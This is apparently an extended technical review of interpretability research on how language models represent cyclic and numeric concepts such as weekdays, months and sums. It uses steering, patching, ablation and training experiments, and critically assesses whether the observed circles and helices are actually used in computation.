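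To measure how natural these outputs are, Wurgaft and colleagues compute the distance from each output $p$ to the nearest point $q$ on the output curve:

$$D(p,q) = -\log \sum_i \sqrt{p_i q_i}$$

The total distance from the output curve over the 50 points is 0.34 for the curved weekday path and 0.93 for the straight one. For months, the totals are 0.36 and 1.09. These distances are fairly small. A distribution with all its probability on one day is 0.35 away from one split evenly between two days, so even the straight weekday path's total over all 50 points is less than three times that distance.

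The researchers also ran the test in reverse. They chose 20 target distributions along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce them. The search started on the straight line and could adjust the first 32 PCA dimensions. It did not use the location of the activation curve, yet the activations it found were much nearer to that curve than the straight line is. The researchers measured this closeness with an $R^2$ that equals 1 if every point lies exactly on the curve.

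| Task | Steering distance, curved / straight | Reverse search, $R^2$, found path / straight |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 / 0.93 | 0.77 / 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 / 1.09 | 0.75 / 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 / 6.95 | 0.78 / 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 / 13.49 | 0.47 / 0.24 |

The letter and age tasks use similar addition problems, but their averages lie on open curves. The curved path does better in both directions in all four tasks.

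I find the reverse search more informative than forward steering because it moved towards natural activations, even though many others could in principle produce the same output. However, the score is somewhat lenient because it ignores movement outside the few directions that contain 99% of the curve's variance, so a path could leave the curve in other directions without lowering its score.

### The straight line through a flat circle

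It is natural to blame the jumps on the straight line cutting across the circle, but a flat circle would not produce them. In the toy weekday network, each day's logit is the dot product of the activation with that day's direction. Tuesday and Friday are three steps apart, or 154.3 degrees. A point a fraction $t$ of the way along the straight line between them is

$$h(t) = (1-t)\,h_{Tue} + t\,h_{Fri}$$

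As $t$ grows, the angle of $h(t)$ turns from Tuesday to Friday. The day closest in angle has the highest logit, so the top answer starts as Tuesday and changes to Wednesday at 36% of the way, Thursday at 50% and Friday at 64%.

What does change is the length of the vector. At the midpoint it is

$$r\cos(77.1^\circ) \approx 0.22\,r$$

With $r = 10$, Wednesday and Thursday each have about 40% of the probability among the seven days at the midpoint, and Tuesday and Friday have about 9% each. The shrinkage can also explain why unrelated tokens gain probability. Suppose we treat all other tokens as one token with a fixed logit of 4. Its share of the probability is 0.2% at either end of the line and 74% at the midpoint, because the logits of the days have fallen.

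A flat circle therefore accounts for the loss of confidence and the rise of unrelated tokens, but not for jumps from Tuesday to Friday. It would produce a jump between two opposite months, such as January and July, because the line between them passes through the centre. However, only 12 of the 132 ordered pairs of months are opposite, and weekdays have no opposite pairs.

Explaining the jumps requires something more, and a loop that bends out of the plane would be enough. Suppose the dot product between two days' vectors is 1 for the same day and halves with each day of separation, to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Halfway along the straight line from Tuesday to Friday, those two days each score $(1 + 0.125)/2 = 0.56$, while Wednesday and Thursday each score $(0.5 + 0.25)/2 = 0.375$. Tuesday scores highest along the first half of the line and Friday along the second, so the days between never do.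 The seven vectors still form a perfect circle in their top two principal components, which explain 61% of the variance, so a plot of those components would not show that the loop bends out of the plane.

The layers after layer 28 could also produce jumps by transforming the activation nonlinearly. Either way, the jumps are evidence against a flat circle with a simple readout, but not evidence that the model computes its answer by moving around the circle.

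### Curvature or closeness to natural states

Steering along the curve differs from steering along the straight line in more than curvature, because only the curve passes through the Wednesday and Thursday averages. Putting the average activation for "Wednesday" answers into a layer just before the output should make the model answer "Wednesday", however the days are arranged. If the seven averages were scrambled around the plane, a curve drawn through them in calendar order would still give the answers in calendar order.

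Seven states that weren't arranged in calendar order would give much the same result. If every pair of days were equally far apart, a path through the average activations for Tuesday, Wednesday, Thursday and Friday would still produce those answers in turn, and a straight line from Tuesday to Friday would still skip Wednesday and Thursday. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore draw a stronger conclusion than the curved path's advantage supports. It supports only the claim that outputs are more natural when activations stay close to states the model normally produces.

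Testing a path of straight segments from each day's average to the next would help distinguish the explanations. This path passes through the same natural states as the smooth curve but has no curvature between them. If it worked as well as the smooth curve, the curvature of the arcs would matter little. Wurgaft and colleagues compare the curve only with the direct line.

Straight-line steering also replaces the whole activation, while curved steering replaces only the part in the PCA subspace. This should make almost no difference for weekdays, because the activations from the 49 weekday questions can vary in at most 48 directions, and the PCA subspace can hold all of that variation. The same is true of the 48 letter questions. The difference could matter more for the 909 questions about ages, where the straight path may look worse partly because it erases more of the prompt's original activation.

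The curve may also leave the region of activations that occur naturally. Gupta and colleagues looked for inputs that would put Llama between two weekdays, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." As the wording became less certain, activations at the end of the sentence moved from one day straight towards the centre of the circle, instead of around it towards the other day. When the two days were equally likely, activations were 21 to 27% closer to the centre than when the day was certain. In web text, weekday activations formed seven separate clusters after the researchers subtracted the shift that the preceding words caused equally for all days.

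Wurgaft and colleagues found a compatible result in a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B. When they made the weekday questions harder by asking about up to 20 days ahead, the answers formed a stack of circles, and steering around the circles for larger numbers of days gave less certain outputs. In both studies, uncertainty varies along a direction separate from movement around the circle. However, Gupta and colleagues took their measurements at other token positions and on other prompts, so the results don't show whether activations at the last token ever fall on the arcs between answers.

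### Steering just before the answer

Intervening at layer 28 is a good way to control the answer but a poor way to learn how the model found it, because by then the model mostly just has to turn the activation into probabilities. If the model often gives some probability to the days next to its answer, activations for neighbouring answers will probably be similar too. We should therefore expect some match between the two curves, whatever the model did in earlier layers.

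Gupta and colleagues used the same questions to compare steering at two tokens. At the token for the starting day, steering along the weekday curve produced the intended answer about 70% of the time up to layer 14, but never by layer 22. At the last token, it never worked before layer 18 but reached 83% by layer 31. So the starting-day circle is active at an earlier stage than the answer circle. On these questions, the stepped response to early steering came from the starting-day circle, and the smooth response to late steering came from the answer circle.

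The smooth response at layer 28 is real, but it is evidence about the last stage of the computation. To show that the model uses a circle to add days, an experimenter would have to change the starting day or the number of days and show that an intermediate state rotates by the matching angle before the model produces its answer. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that all their experiments manipulate outputs directly, and they list intermediate variables as future work.

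### Grids and a simulated car

Two more experiments test whether the results extend beyond the calendar. In the first, Wurgaft and colleagues assigned unrelated nouns to the nodes of a 5 × 5 grid and gave Llama a 2,048-word random walk, in which each word was a grid neighbour of the one before. From this prompt alone, the model learned which words could follow which, and its activations formed a curved sheet laid out like the grid. Distances along the sheet correlated at 0.99 with distances along the corresponding surface of outputs, compared with 0.90 for straight-line distances.

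Steering along one coordinate of the sheet moved the predictions along a row or column while barely changing the other coordinate. Straight-line steering again produced jumps. A 9 × 9 cylinder gave similar results. This extends the finding to two dimensions. However, the researchers used the true grid positions to fit the sheet, so a path along a row passes through the averages for the words in that row. As before, the orderly outputs could come from visiting natural states in the right order.

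The second experiment used a small network that predicts video frames of a car in a valley. On a straight path between two of the car's positions, the decoded images showed a blurred or ambiguously placed car, while on the curved path the car moved smoothly. These images are useful evidence because they are the network's real output. The reported correlation of 0.99 between the activation and output curves is much weaker evidence, because the researchers calculated the "output" probabilities for each position from the distances between activations and that position's average activation. The two curves therefore agree partly by definition.

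### Circles from word statistics

The strongest argument that these circles are by-products is that they can arise in models that do no calendar arithmetic. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) derive the circles from how often words occur near each other. They study word embeddings, which assign each word one fixed vector and are trained only on these co-occurrences.

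The derivation starts from a symmetry. Suppose that how often two months occur together, relative to chance, depends only on how far apart they are in the year. A table of these scores then has the same values in every row, shifted by one place. The main patterns of variation in any such table are sines and cosines, and word embeddings learn the largest ones. The vector for a month at angle $\theta$ on the calendar is therefore proportional to

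$$(a_1\cos\theta,\; a_1\sin\theta,\; a_2\cos 2\theta,\; a_2\sin 2\theta,\; \ldots)$$

The first pair of coordinates traces a circle. In text, the scores for months fall off roughly exponentially with distance, which makes $a_1$ the largest coefficient but leaves the others above zero. The months therefore form a circle in the top two dimensions and a loop that bends through the remaining dimensions. Karkada and colleagues confirmed these predictions in embeddings trained on Wikipedia and found the same geometry inside large language models.

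The embeddings still arranged the months in the right order around a circle when the researchers removed all co-occurrences between months from the Wikipedia statistics. (They left out "May", which has other meanings.) Seasonal words make this possible. "Ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", and many such words together contain enough information to recover the order of the months.

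Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, obtained a month circle from an even simpler task. They recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each passage, ignoring word order, and trained an autoencoder to compress each record into 1,000 numbers and then recover it. The months formed a circle in the learned weights, as they did when the researchers applied PCA directly to the data. This arrangement helps with compression because related words can help reconstruct each other, as "December" does for "Christmas". In a smaller test with 12 artificial features correlated in a cycle, the circle appeared when the network had few dimensions but not when it had enough to give each feature its own.

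These results, together with GPT-2's failure at calendar arithmetic, mean that finding a circle is almost no evidence that a model calculates with it. We should expect training on text to produce a circle whether or not later layers use its shape.

The theory may also explain the jumps. Similarity falls off exponentially, as in the example where it halves with each day and the straight line skips the days in between. If weekdays follow the pattern that Karkada and colleagues found for months, word statistics and a simple readout could produce both the circle and the jumps. They tested the pattern on months and historical years, so this explanation is still a conjecture for weekdays.

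But explaining where a structure came from does not establish what the network does with it. Word statistics could cause a circle to form during training, and later layers could then learn to use it. Karkada and colleagues expect this, and cite line breaking and modular addition as examples. Wurgaft and colleagues add that the statistics of the training text cannot explain the grid, since its layout existed only in the prompt. They are right, but a random walk also creates co-occurrence statistics within the prompt, because words that are neighbours on the grid keep appearing next to each other. The grid shows that the geometry can form without relying on the training text's statistics, but not whether the model needs the geometry to make its predictions.

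The evidence on months is mixed. Patching experiments by Engels and colleagues show that Llama 3 8B can take the starting month from a circular subspace, which supports the claim that the circle affects the model's output. But Gupta and colleagues cite evidence that Llama reasons about cyclic concepts with base-10 addition. If so, the model gets the starting month from the circle but doesn't do the addition by moving around it.

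## Number features in addition and month arithmetic

A model that stores August on a circle of months still has to calculate the answer to "What month is six months after August?" It could move six steps around the circle, or it could treat August as 8, add 6 to get 14, and convert 14 to February. Research on how language models add ordinary numbers can help tell these methods apart.

### Storing a number on several circles

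*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studies how three open models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, add two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% of the sums correctly, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%. Most of the detailed results are for GPT-J, which has simpler MLPs than Llama.

They first recorded GPT-J's residual stream after its first layer for every whole number from 0 to 360. Much of the variation repeated every 2, 5 or 10 numbers. Between 0 and 99, the activations also moved steadily along one main direction. A single formula covers both patterns:

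$$h_a \approx C\left(a,\; \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\; \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\; \ldots,\; \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\; \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right)^\top$$

Here $a$ is the number, the periods $T_1$ to $T_4$ are 2, 5, 10 and 100, and $C$ is a matrix fitted by regression. With a single period, the formula describes an ordinary helix, which goes round a circle while rising along an axis. With four periods, four circles share one axis, and Kantamneni and Tegmark also call this a helix.

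Each pair of sine and cosine terms places the number $a$ on a circle with period $T$, at an angle of $360a/T$ degrees. The numbers 14 and 15 are only 3.6 degrees apart on the circle with period 100, but 36 degrees apart on the circle with period 10 and opposite each other on the circle with period 2. The numbers 14 and 24 coincide on the three circles with shorter periods and are 36 degrees apart on the circle with period 100. The period-100 circle and the linear term therefore give the rough size of a number, while the other circles separate it from its neighbours.

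A model could add numbers using the linear term alone only if that term were extremely precise. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a straight line to GPT-J's representations of 0 to 99, with an $R^2$ of 0.997, and tried to add numbers by adding points on the line. For sums up to 100, this gave the right answer less than 20% of the time, whereas GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time.

Numbers placed on a circle can be added by adding their angles. With a period of 10, the number 8 is at 288 degrees and 6 is at 216. The sum is 504 degrees, which is one full turn plus 144, the position of 4, the units digit of 14. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add this way on all the circles at once. They call this the Clock algorithm, after earlier work on small networks.

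### Replacing activations with fitted helices

To test whether the helix matters, they ran the model on one sum, such as 20 + 6, and replaced the activation at the first number with the formula's prediction for a different number, such as 8. They measured how much this raised the logit of the new answer, here 14, on average over 100 pairs of prompts.

At the best layer for each method, the helix raised this logit by 7.21 in GPT-J, compared with 8.34 for the real activation from the other prompt, 6.13 for the first nine principal components of that activation, and 3.09 for a polynomial of the same size. The helix raised the logit more than PCA did, even though PCA started from the real activation and kept the directions with the most variance. This is good interchange evidence for the effect claim, because the helix formula has only nine terms and leaves out everything else in the activation.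 But a higher logit doesn't guarantee that the model would give the new answer, since other answers may still score higher.

A helix fitted to 80% of the numbers still worked for the other 20%, while one fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect. These controls show that the numbers follow a regular layout and that the formula does not work merely because it is flexible enough to fit anything. As in the toy weekday network, though, these patches cannot show whether later layers use that layout.

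Removing the helix dimensions from GPT-J harmed addition about as much as removing the whole activation at that token, which is evidence that these dimensions are necessary. Removing the whole activation gives an upper limit on the damage, but removing other nine-dimensional subspaces would have better shown how specific the effect is to the helix dimensions.

On three of the five other tasks tested, the nine principal components did better than the helix: dividing by 5 and dropping the remainder (5.24 against 4.55), multiplying by 1.5 (6.65 against 5.16), and solving $x - a = 0$ for $x$ (4.77 against 4.56). On the division task, the polynomial did as well as the helix. The multiplication result matters most, because the helix achieved only 66% of the effect of the real activation, compared with 86% for addition. GPT-J's activations must contain information about numbers that the helix leaves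 out and that some tasks use, so a structure that supports addition is not necessarily the model's complete representation of a number.

### From two numbers to their sum

Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J's activations at the equals sign, the final token of the prompt, where the model produces the answer, fit a helix for the sum $a + b$. They then traced which components build this helix. They measured each component's total effect by patching its output, and its direct effect on the logits by path patching.

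Patching 20 of the 448 attention heads achieved 83.9% of the effect of patching them all. Eleven of these heads mostly copy the helices for $a$ and $b$ to the final token, where later MLPs use them. Five mostly send the helix for the sum to the output, and the other four do some of both. The MLPs matter more than the heads. Those in layers 14 to 18 have mainly indirect effects, and their outputs fit the sum's helix better and better, which suggests they construct it. From layer 19 onwards, the MLPs increasingly affect the logits directly, which suggests they convert the helix into an answer.

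The researchers also combined the helix with restrictions on the paths. They replaced the outputs of the copying heads with fitted helices for $a$ and $b$, and those of the five answer heads with fitted helices for the sum, which they allowed to reach only the logits. Together with the four mixed heads, these replacements kept almost 80% of the effect of the 20 heads' real outputs. This experiment comes closer to path evidence for a geometric structure than anything in the line-breaking or weekday studies, because it limits both what the heads send and where some of it can go.

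One step is missing. To turn one circle by the angle of another, the MLPs would need to compute something like

$$\cos(\alpha + \beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate this calculation. They showed that the inputs are helices for $a$ and $b$ and the output is a helix for the sum, but other methods could produce the same output from those inputs. They point out that small networks can do modular addition with at least two algorithms.

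GPT-J's ordinary mistakes offer some further support. Its wrong answers were 10 too low 45.7% of the time and 10 too high 27.9% of the time. A model that reads its answer from these circles would be prone to such errors, because numbers 10 apart share the same position on each of the three fast circles. A model that handled units and tens separately could make the same mistakes, so they aren't specific evidence for the Clock algorithm.

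### Adding months in base 10

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked whether Llama-3.1-8B uses the same mechanism for months. If the model rotated around a 12-month circle, its intermediate result for "six months after August" would be the position for February, whereas if it added in base 10, the result would be 14.

They located the intermediate results with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a subspace so that exchanging its contents between prompts produces the output a hypothesis predicts. At the final token, just before the MLP in layer 18, exchanging the subspace for the starting month gave the predicted answer almost every time. Just after that MLP, its success rate fell by about 80 percentage points, while exchanging the subspace for the answer began to work almost perfectly. The same happened with weekdays, hours and ordinary sums,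 so the model appears to do all these additions in that MLP.

To find out what form the result takes, the researchers swapped it between tasks. When they copied the answer subspace from a prompt such as "6+8=" into a question about months, the model answered February about as reliably as it normally answers month questions. Copying in the opposite direction, from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum, tended to make the model answer 14. In over 60% of these cases the model gave the predicted number or that number plus 100, and it never answered with a month.

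This patching test separates the two hypotheses well because months 3 and 15, counted from the start of the calendar, are both March and would have the same position on a 12-month circle. When copied into a sum, however, their representations produced 3 and 15. On questions that Llama got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", the patch still produced the correct sum in 63% of cases. On those questions, the model could add but had trouble converting the sum into a month.

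Llama's ordinary answers fit this explanation. It answered every month question correctly when the sum was 12 or less, but only 55% of them when the sum went past December. On a circle, the step from December to January is like any other. Part of the gap could come from larger offsets, but most errors on offsets of up to a year also involved passing December.

The model represents the sums themselves on circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. Feucht and colleagues trained probes for these circles on ordinary addition, then used them to set the sum to a new value in questions about months, weekdays and hours. The model's answers changed to match the new sum. This bears on the claim about shape because the experiment sets the angle on each circle to the value the hypothesis specifies. However, they had to make the circles ten times their normal size, so the edited activations were probably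 off-distribution. They also concede that these features alone may not fully control the answer.

Their analysis of individual neurons partly supplies the step missing from the Clock account. Most of the effect of the layer 18 MLP on these tasks comes from 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the total. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other neurons in that MLP to zero reduced it only to 86%. Each neuron in Llama's MLPs multiplies two readings of the activation. In about 17 of the 28, one reading responds to the starting month, day or hour and the other to the number to be added, so the neuron computes the kind of product the trigonometric formula needs. The neurons fall into groups by period, and within each group their outputs add up to a vector that points to the sum.

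Patching experiments by Engels and colleagues showed that the visible 12-month circle carries the starting month at that month's token. At the final token, probes did not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, well after the model had added the numbers. The probes searched only the top five principal components, so they could have missed a circle in directions with less variance. Together with the exchanges between tasks, these results still suggest that the circle is a format for the input month and the output answer. Llama-3.1-8B does not add the numbers by rotating this circle.

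### How much of a probe's effect the shape keeps

A probe for a sum or a digit usually finds a subspace with more dimensions than the shape inside it, so the subspace may affect the answer mostly through directions unrelated to the shape. In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the effect remains when they ablate only the directions the shape occupies.

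They used the same three models as Kantamneni and Tegmark, with addition and multiplication problems that the models answered correctly. At the final token, they looked for 108 concepts, such as the units digit of the answer or the number to carry, at five layers and with three ways of preprocessing the activations. They call each combination of model, task, layer, concept and preprocessing a cell. They fitted several shapes in each cell, and the best fit was usually a "ribbon", their name for a helix whose radius changes with the number.

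Across 1,330 cells, mean-ablating the whole probe subspace reduced accuracy by an average of 12.6 percentage points. Ablating only the shape's directions reduced it by 7.7 points, or 61% as much. The shape had at most five dimensions, compared with a median of nine for the probe subspace, so its directions account for a fair amount of the effect given how few they are.

Results varied widely around the average. For addition, the shape kept 70% of the probe's effect in GPT-J but only 32% in Llama, where ablating the probe subspace lowered performance by just 6.3 points. This agrees with Kantamneni and Tegmark, who found that the helix for the sum explained less of Llama's behaviour than of GPT-J's. They suggest that Llama may use additional methods.

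Kumar and colleagues call a cell causally active if ablating the shape's directions changes the correct answer's logit by at least 0.5 more than ablating random subspaces of the same size. Of the 337 cells for their core concepts, which are the main quantities in written arithmetic, 154 (46%) met this threshold, and 66 (20%) met a threshold of 1.0. Ablating a well-fitting shape at this token therefore had little effect on the answer in more than half of these cells. Redundant copies of the information could explain some of these small effects.

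The researchers also tested whether each shape belongs to the concept being probed or to a related one. In $23 \times 17 = 391$, the final digit depends entirely on $3 \times 7 = 21$, so a probe for the final digit could pick up a representation of 21. They removed the directions of related concepts and checked whether the evidence for the shape became stronger or weaker. It became stronger in only 19% of cells, and they count the shapes in those cells as "owned" by the concept. Owned shapes were causally active about as often as the rest (41% against 42%). Only 46 of the 1,330 cells met all of the criteria for decoding, shape, ownership and effect.

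The 61% figure supports the effect claim for the shape's directions, but no ablation result supports the shape claim. The random subspaces came from the whole activation space, so testing whether the shape's directions are especially important would require comparing them with other subspaces of the same size inside the probe subspace.

### Training a model towards ideal circles

The studies described so far change activations while the model is running. Todd and colleagues instead trained Llama-3.1-8B to arrange its activations more neatly and checked whether its answers improved. They did not score the answers during training.

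They extended the month questions to offsets of up to 95 months, which gave 1,074 questions. The original model answered 36.3% correctly. They then trained a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small correction to the weights of an otherwise frozen model, in the MLP of layer 4. The training objective looked at the final token in layer 18, where Feucht and colleagues had located the addition. For the starting month and for the offset, it used circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20, found by probes trained on ordinary sums. The main part of the objective was

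$$\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v \in V}\frac{\|\hat\mu_v - \mu_v\|^2}{r_0^2}$$

where $\hat\mu_v$ is the average position of all questions with the value $v$, $\mu_v$ is the ideal point for $v$ on the circle, and $r_0$ measures how widely the original model's averages are spread. A second part controlled the scatter of questions around their averages.

Accuracy rose to 73.3% with the adapter trained on geometry, compared with 71.9% for the best adapter trained on correct answers. Both adapters were trained only on questions with sums up to 24. On sums from 49 to 96, the geometry adapter raised accuracy from 27.4% to 67.9%. These figures come from the best settings the researchers found. When they chose settings by performance on sums from 25 to 36, both kinds of training reached 62.8%. This suggests that training on the geometry worked about as well as training on the answers.

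They also tried other targets, which help to show what the ideal circles contribute:

| Training target for the month and offset | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 36.3% |
| Ideal circles with the values shuffled | 10.2% |
| Ideal circles in random planes | 28.4% |
| The number itself, read by a linear probe | 45.9% |
| Evenly spaced points on a line | 60.5% |
| The model's own averages, spread further apart | 61.9% |
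| Ideal positions for period 2 only | 63.0% |
| Ideal circles for periods 2, 5, 10 and 20 | 73.3% |

The shuffled and random targets made the model worse, so the gain depends on putting the right values in suitable planes. The ideal circles also beat the model's own averages in the same planes by 11 points, which is evidence that their shape helps as a training target. But much of the gain does not require circles. With a period of 2, the "circle" is two points, one for odd numbers and one for even, and training on these alone produced 27 of the 37 points gained, while training on points along a line produced 24.

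### Sharper circles without better answers

Todd and colleagues tested whether the model improved because later layers now read a neater circle. If so, copying that circle into the original model should help. They ran both models on the same question and replaced the original model's position in the trained planes with the trained model's position, an interchange between two models instead of two prompts. Accuracy went from 36.3% to 37.3%, no better than after copying a random subspace of the same size.

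They then copied the activations along the 16 directions in which the two models differed most, again at the final token in layer 18. This raised accuracy to 68.9%, recovering 88% of the gain from training. Copying along 64 directions raised it to 73.0%. The adapter changes only layer 4, so the layers after 18 have the same weights in both models. Almost all of the improvement must therefore be present in the final token's activation at layer 18, in a fairly small subspace that the training objective did not target.

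The useful content of these 16 directions is mainly the sum, even though the offset accounts for more of the variance in the difference between the two models' activations (64%, compared with 44% for the sum; the figures overlap because the two quantities are related). The researchers tested this by replacing the contents of the 16 directions with averages. The original model scored 60.5% when they used the average for all questions with the same sum. When they used the average for all questions with the same offset, it scored 22.2%, which is worse than with no patch.

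This suggests an explanation for the failed patch. The trained planes hold the starting month and the offset, but by this point the model has already computed a sum. Feucht and colleagues found that exchanging the starting month at the final token loses most of its effect after the MLP in layer 18. If later layers no longer read the month and offset there, making them neater comes too late to help. Training can still work because the adapter sits much earlier. To make the month and offset neater in layer 18, it has to change how the model processes them from layer 4 onwards, which also gives the addition cleaner inputs. The neat circles and the better answers would then have a common cause, and the circles at layer 18 would not cause the answers.

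The failed patch does not refute the base-10 account, because it tested circles for the month and offset, while the evidence from Feucht and colleagues concerns the sum, which the successful patch restored. The trained planes may also still affect the answer. The original model already had a rougher version of the same information in those planes, and the experiment tested only whether a sharper version would be enough to improve that model. To test whether the trained model's gain depends on the sharper version, one could copy the original model's rougher circles into the trained model and see whether the gain disappears. Todd and colleagues do not report that experiment.

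The results support a more limited conclusion, that representations of the month and offset in base-10 circles are tied closely enough to the model's calculation that improving them through training improves the answers. This is useful evidence about how to train the model, but it does not establish that later layers read the circles where the researchers measured them, because training can change many things at once.

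### Two ways to remove the character count

The line-breaking experiments by Todd and colleagues show a similar gap between what helps in training and what the model needs. Before training, Llama predicted newlines an average of 13.5 characters too early. Training it towards an ideal helix for the character count in layer 5 reduced this error to 7.3, while ordinary training reduced it to 4.6. As with months, copying only the improved helix into the original model had little effect, leaving the error at 12.9.

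They also ablated the count in the original model, using two three-dimensional subspaces. One contains the top three principal components of the average activations for each count. The other, which they call the helix frame, contains three probe directions, two for the circular part of the helix and one for the count itself. Removing the principal components raised the error from 7.6 to 22.5 characters on lines 150 characters wide. Removing the helix frame had little effect on lines up to that width, but the error grew on longer lines. Removing random subspaces had no effect.

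It may seem strange that removing directions from which a probe can read the count would leave the model's counting almost intact. But the best direction for reading a quantity need not be the direction in which the model stores it. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, $(c + z,\; z)$, where $c$ is the count and $z$ is unrelated variation that averages zero. A probe can recover $c$ exactly by subtracting the second coordinate from the first. Removing the probe's direction, $(1, -1)$, leaves

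$$\left(\tfrac{c}{2} + z,\; \tfrac{c}{2} + z\right)$$

which still contains the count. The average activation for each count is $(c, 0)$, so PCA on the averages picks out the first coordinate. Removing that leaves $(0, z)$, and the count is gone. Something like this could explain the results in Llama, though the researchers did not test it. The principal components may also do more damage simply because they account for more of the activation's variation, which the random control does not match.

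The order reverses when the same subspaces serve as training targets:

| Subspace in layer 5 | Effect of removing it from the original model | Error after training towards an ideal helix in it |
|---|---|---|
| Top three principal components | Large increase in error | 13.2 |
| Helix frame | Little effect up to width 150 | 7.3 |
| Random | No effect | 10.6 |

Training the model towards an ideal helix in the principal components, which it clearly needs, barely improved on the original error of 13.5. Training in a random subspace, which the model does not need, achieved nearly half of the gain from the helix frame. This is probably because the model has to track the count more accurately to arrange it neatly in any subspace, and other parts of the network can benefit from that accuracy. Training the model only to make the count readable by a linear probe reduced the error to 7.9, so the helix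 shape itself added only about half a character of improvement. Successful training in a subspace is therefore poor evidence that the original model relies on it, and ablating a subspace that fits an ideal shape can miss the directions that matter most.

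## Graph layouts learned from the prompt

The circles for months and numbers form during training, so experimenters cannot choose how they are arranged. A layout that a model builds from its prompt is easier to control, because the experimenter decides which words are neighbours. The experimenter can then give the model several tasks that depend on the same layout.

Most of this work uses a task that Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) devised in *ICLR* (short for "in-context learning of representations"). They placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a 4 × 4 grid. The prompt is a random walk between horizontal and vertical neighbours, as in the grid experiment by Wurgaft and colleagues, and the model has to continue it with a neighbour of the last word.

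For each word, the researchers averaged Llama-3.1-8B's activations at layer 26 over the last stretch of the walk. After enough steps, the top two principal components of these averages showed the grid. Words on a ring gave a ring. To measure the match, Park and colleagues used the Dirichlet energy,

$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\|h_i - h_j\|^2$$

where $h_i$ is the average activation for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 for neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbours have similar activations. It reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy began to climb steeply, which suggested that the model needs the layout before it can predict the next step.

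Park and colleagues also ran a small causal test. They replaced the last word's coordinates along the top principal components with those of another word, then checked whether the model's top prediction was a neighbour of that other word. On the grid, this happened 57% of the time with two components and 68% with three, compared with 17% without an edit and 16% with a random vector. On the ring, the rates were 61% and 77%, compared with 20% without an edit. They conclude that the components have some causal role but do not fully explain the predictions.

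This supports the effect claim for the next step of the walk. Like the toy weekday network and steering along a fitted grid, it does not support the shape claim.

### Copying what came next last time

*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (ICLR Blogposts) argues that the model could also solve the task without a grid. An induction circuit combines two kinds of attention head. Previous-token heads copy information about each word into the position after it. Induction heads then use this information to attend to the words that followed earlier occurrences of the current word, and predict those words. In a random walk, any word that followed "apple" before must be a neighbour of "apple", so this rule always gives a valid step.

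Zero-ablating the 32 strongest induction heads in Llama-3.1-8B reduced accuracy from about 0.90 to 0.40 but left the grid visible in the model's representations, so an intact grid is not enough for good predictions. Ablating the 32 strongest previous-token heads reduced accuracy to about 0.30 and broke up the grid. These heads may both produce the grid and supply input to the induction heads, which would explain why ablating them had both effects. Ablating 32 random heads left accuracy at about 0.85.

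A toy model shows how copying could produce a grid. Give each word $i$ a random vector $e_i$ and add the average of its neighbours' vectors, where $N(i)$ is the set of neighbours:

$$\tilde e_i = e_i + \frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j \in N(i)} e_j$$

In a space with thousands of dimensions, random vectors are nearly perpendicular. After this step, adjacent words in the middle of the grid have a cosine similarity of about 0.4, diagonal neighbors about 0.1, and words more than two steps apart about zero. PCA on the 16 new vectors recovers the grid. The toy model leaves out a lot, and it doesn't explain why the grid appears only late in the walk even though previous-token heads are active from the start.

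Copying is also compatible with Park and colleagues' edit. If the edit comes before the induction heads, it could make them treat the last word as a different word and look up that word's neighbours. The coordinates would then affect the prediction even if their grid arrangement had no effect.

Exact copying probably isn't the full explanation, though. In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) assigned four words to each grid node and showed the model one of the four at random whenever the walk reached that node. Gemma-2-27B favoured valid neighbours even on word-to-word transitions withheld from the prompt. A circuit that recalls only exact pairs couldn't do this, but a looser form of copying might, because the four words at each node were similar in meaning. The study made no causal interventions.

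Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) intervened in *Belief or Circuitry?* by patching Llama's activation at the last word of a walk on one graph into the same word at the end of a walk on another graph. In late layers, this transferred almost all of the preference for the first graph's neighbours, including neighbours that had never followed that word in the receiving prompt. The transfer is weaker evidence against copying than it looks, because the source prompt would have contained those pairs and a late activation may already hold the copied answer.

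Their steering experiment is harder to explain this way. Adding a single vector, the average difference between grid and ring activations, recovered 45% of the difference in preference, while random and shuffled-label vectors had almost no effect. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that copying and some inference of the graph operate together.

### Using the layout for something else

Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) asked in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* whether models can use these layouts for more than continuing the walk. They call a representation "deployable" for a context if it plays a causal role in the response to that context, and "inert" for that context otherwise. They tested Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters and OLMo 2 13B, on grids and lines of 16 or 25 words.

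Their first experiment compares two versions of nearly the same task. In the first, the walk forms the start of the model's own reply, and the model continues it. In the second, the walk is in the user's message, and the model has to give the next word in its reply, after a few formatting tokens. Across 1,000 random assignments of words, the models reliably chose a valid neighbour in the first version but performed poorly in the second. The layout was about equally clear in both, so a poorer layout can't explain the difference. Extending the walk to 1,500 words didn't improve performance in the second version.

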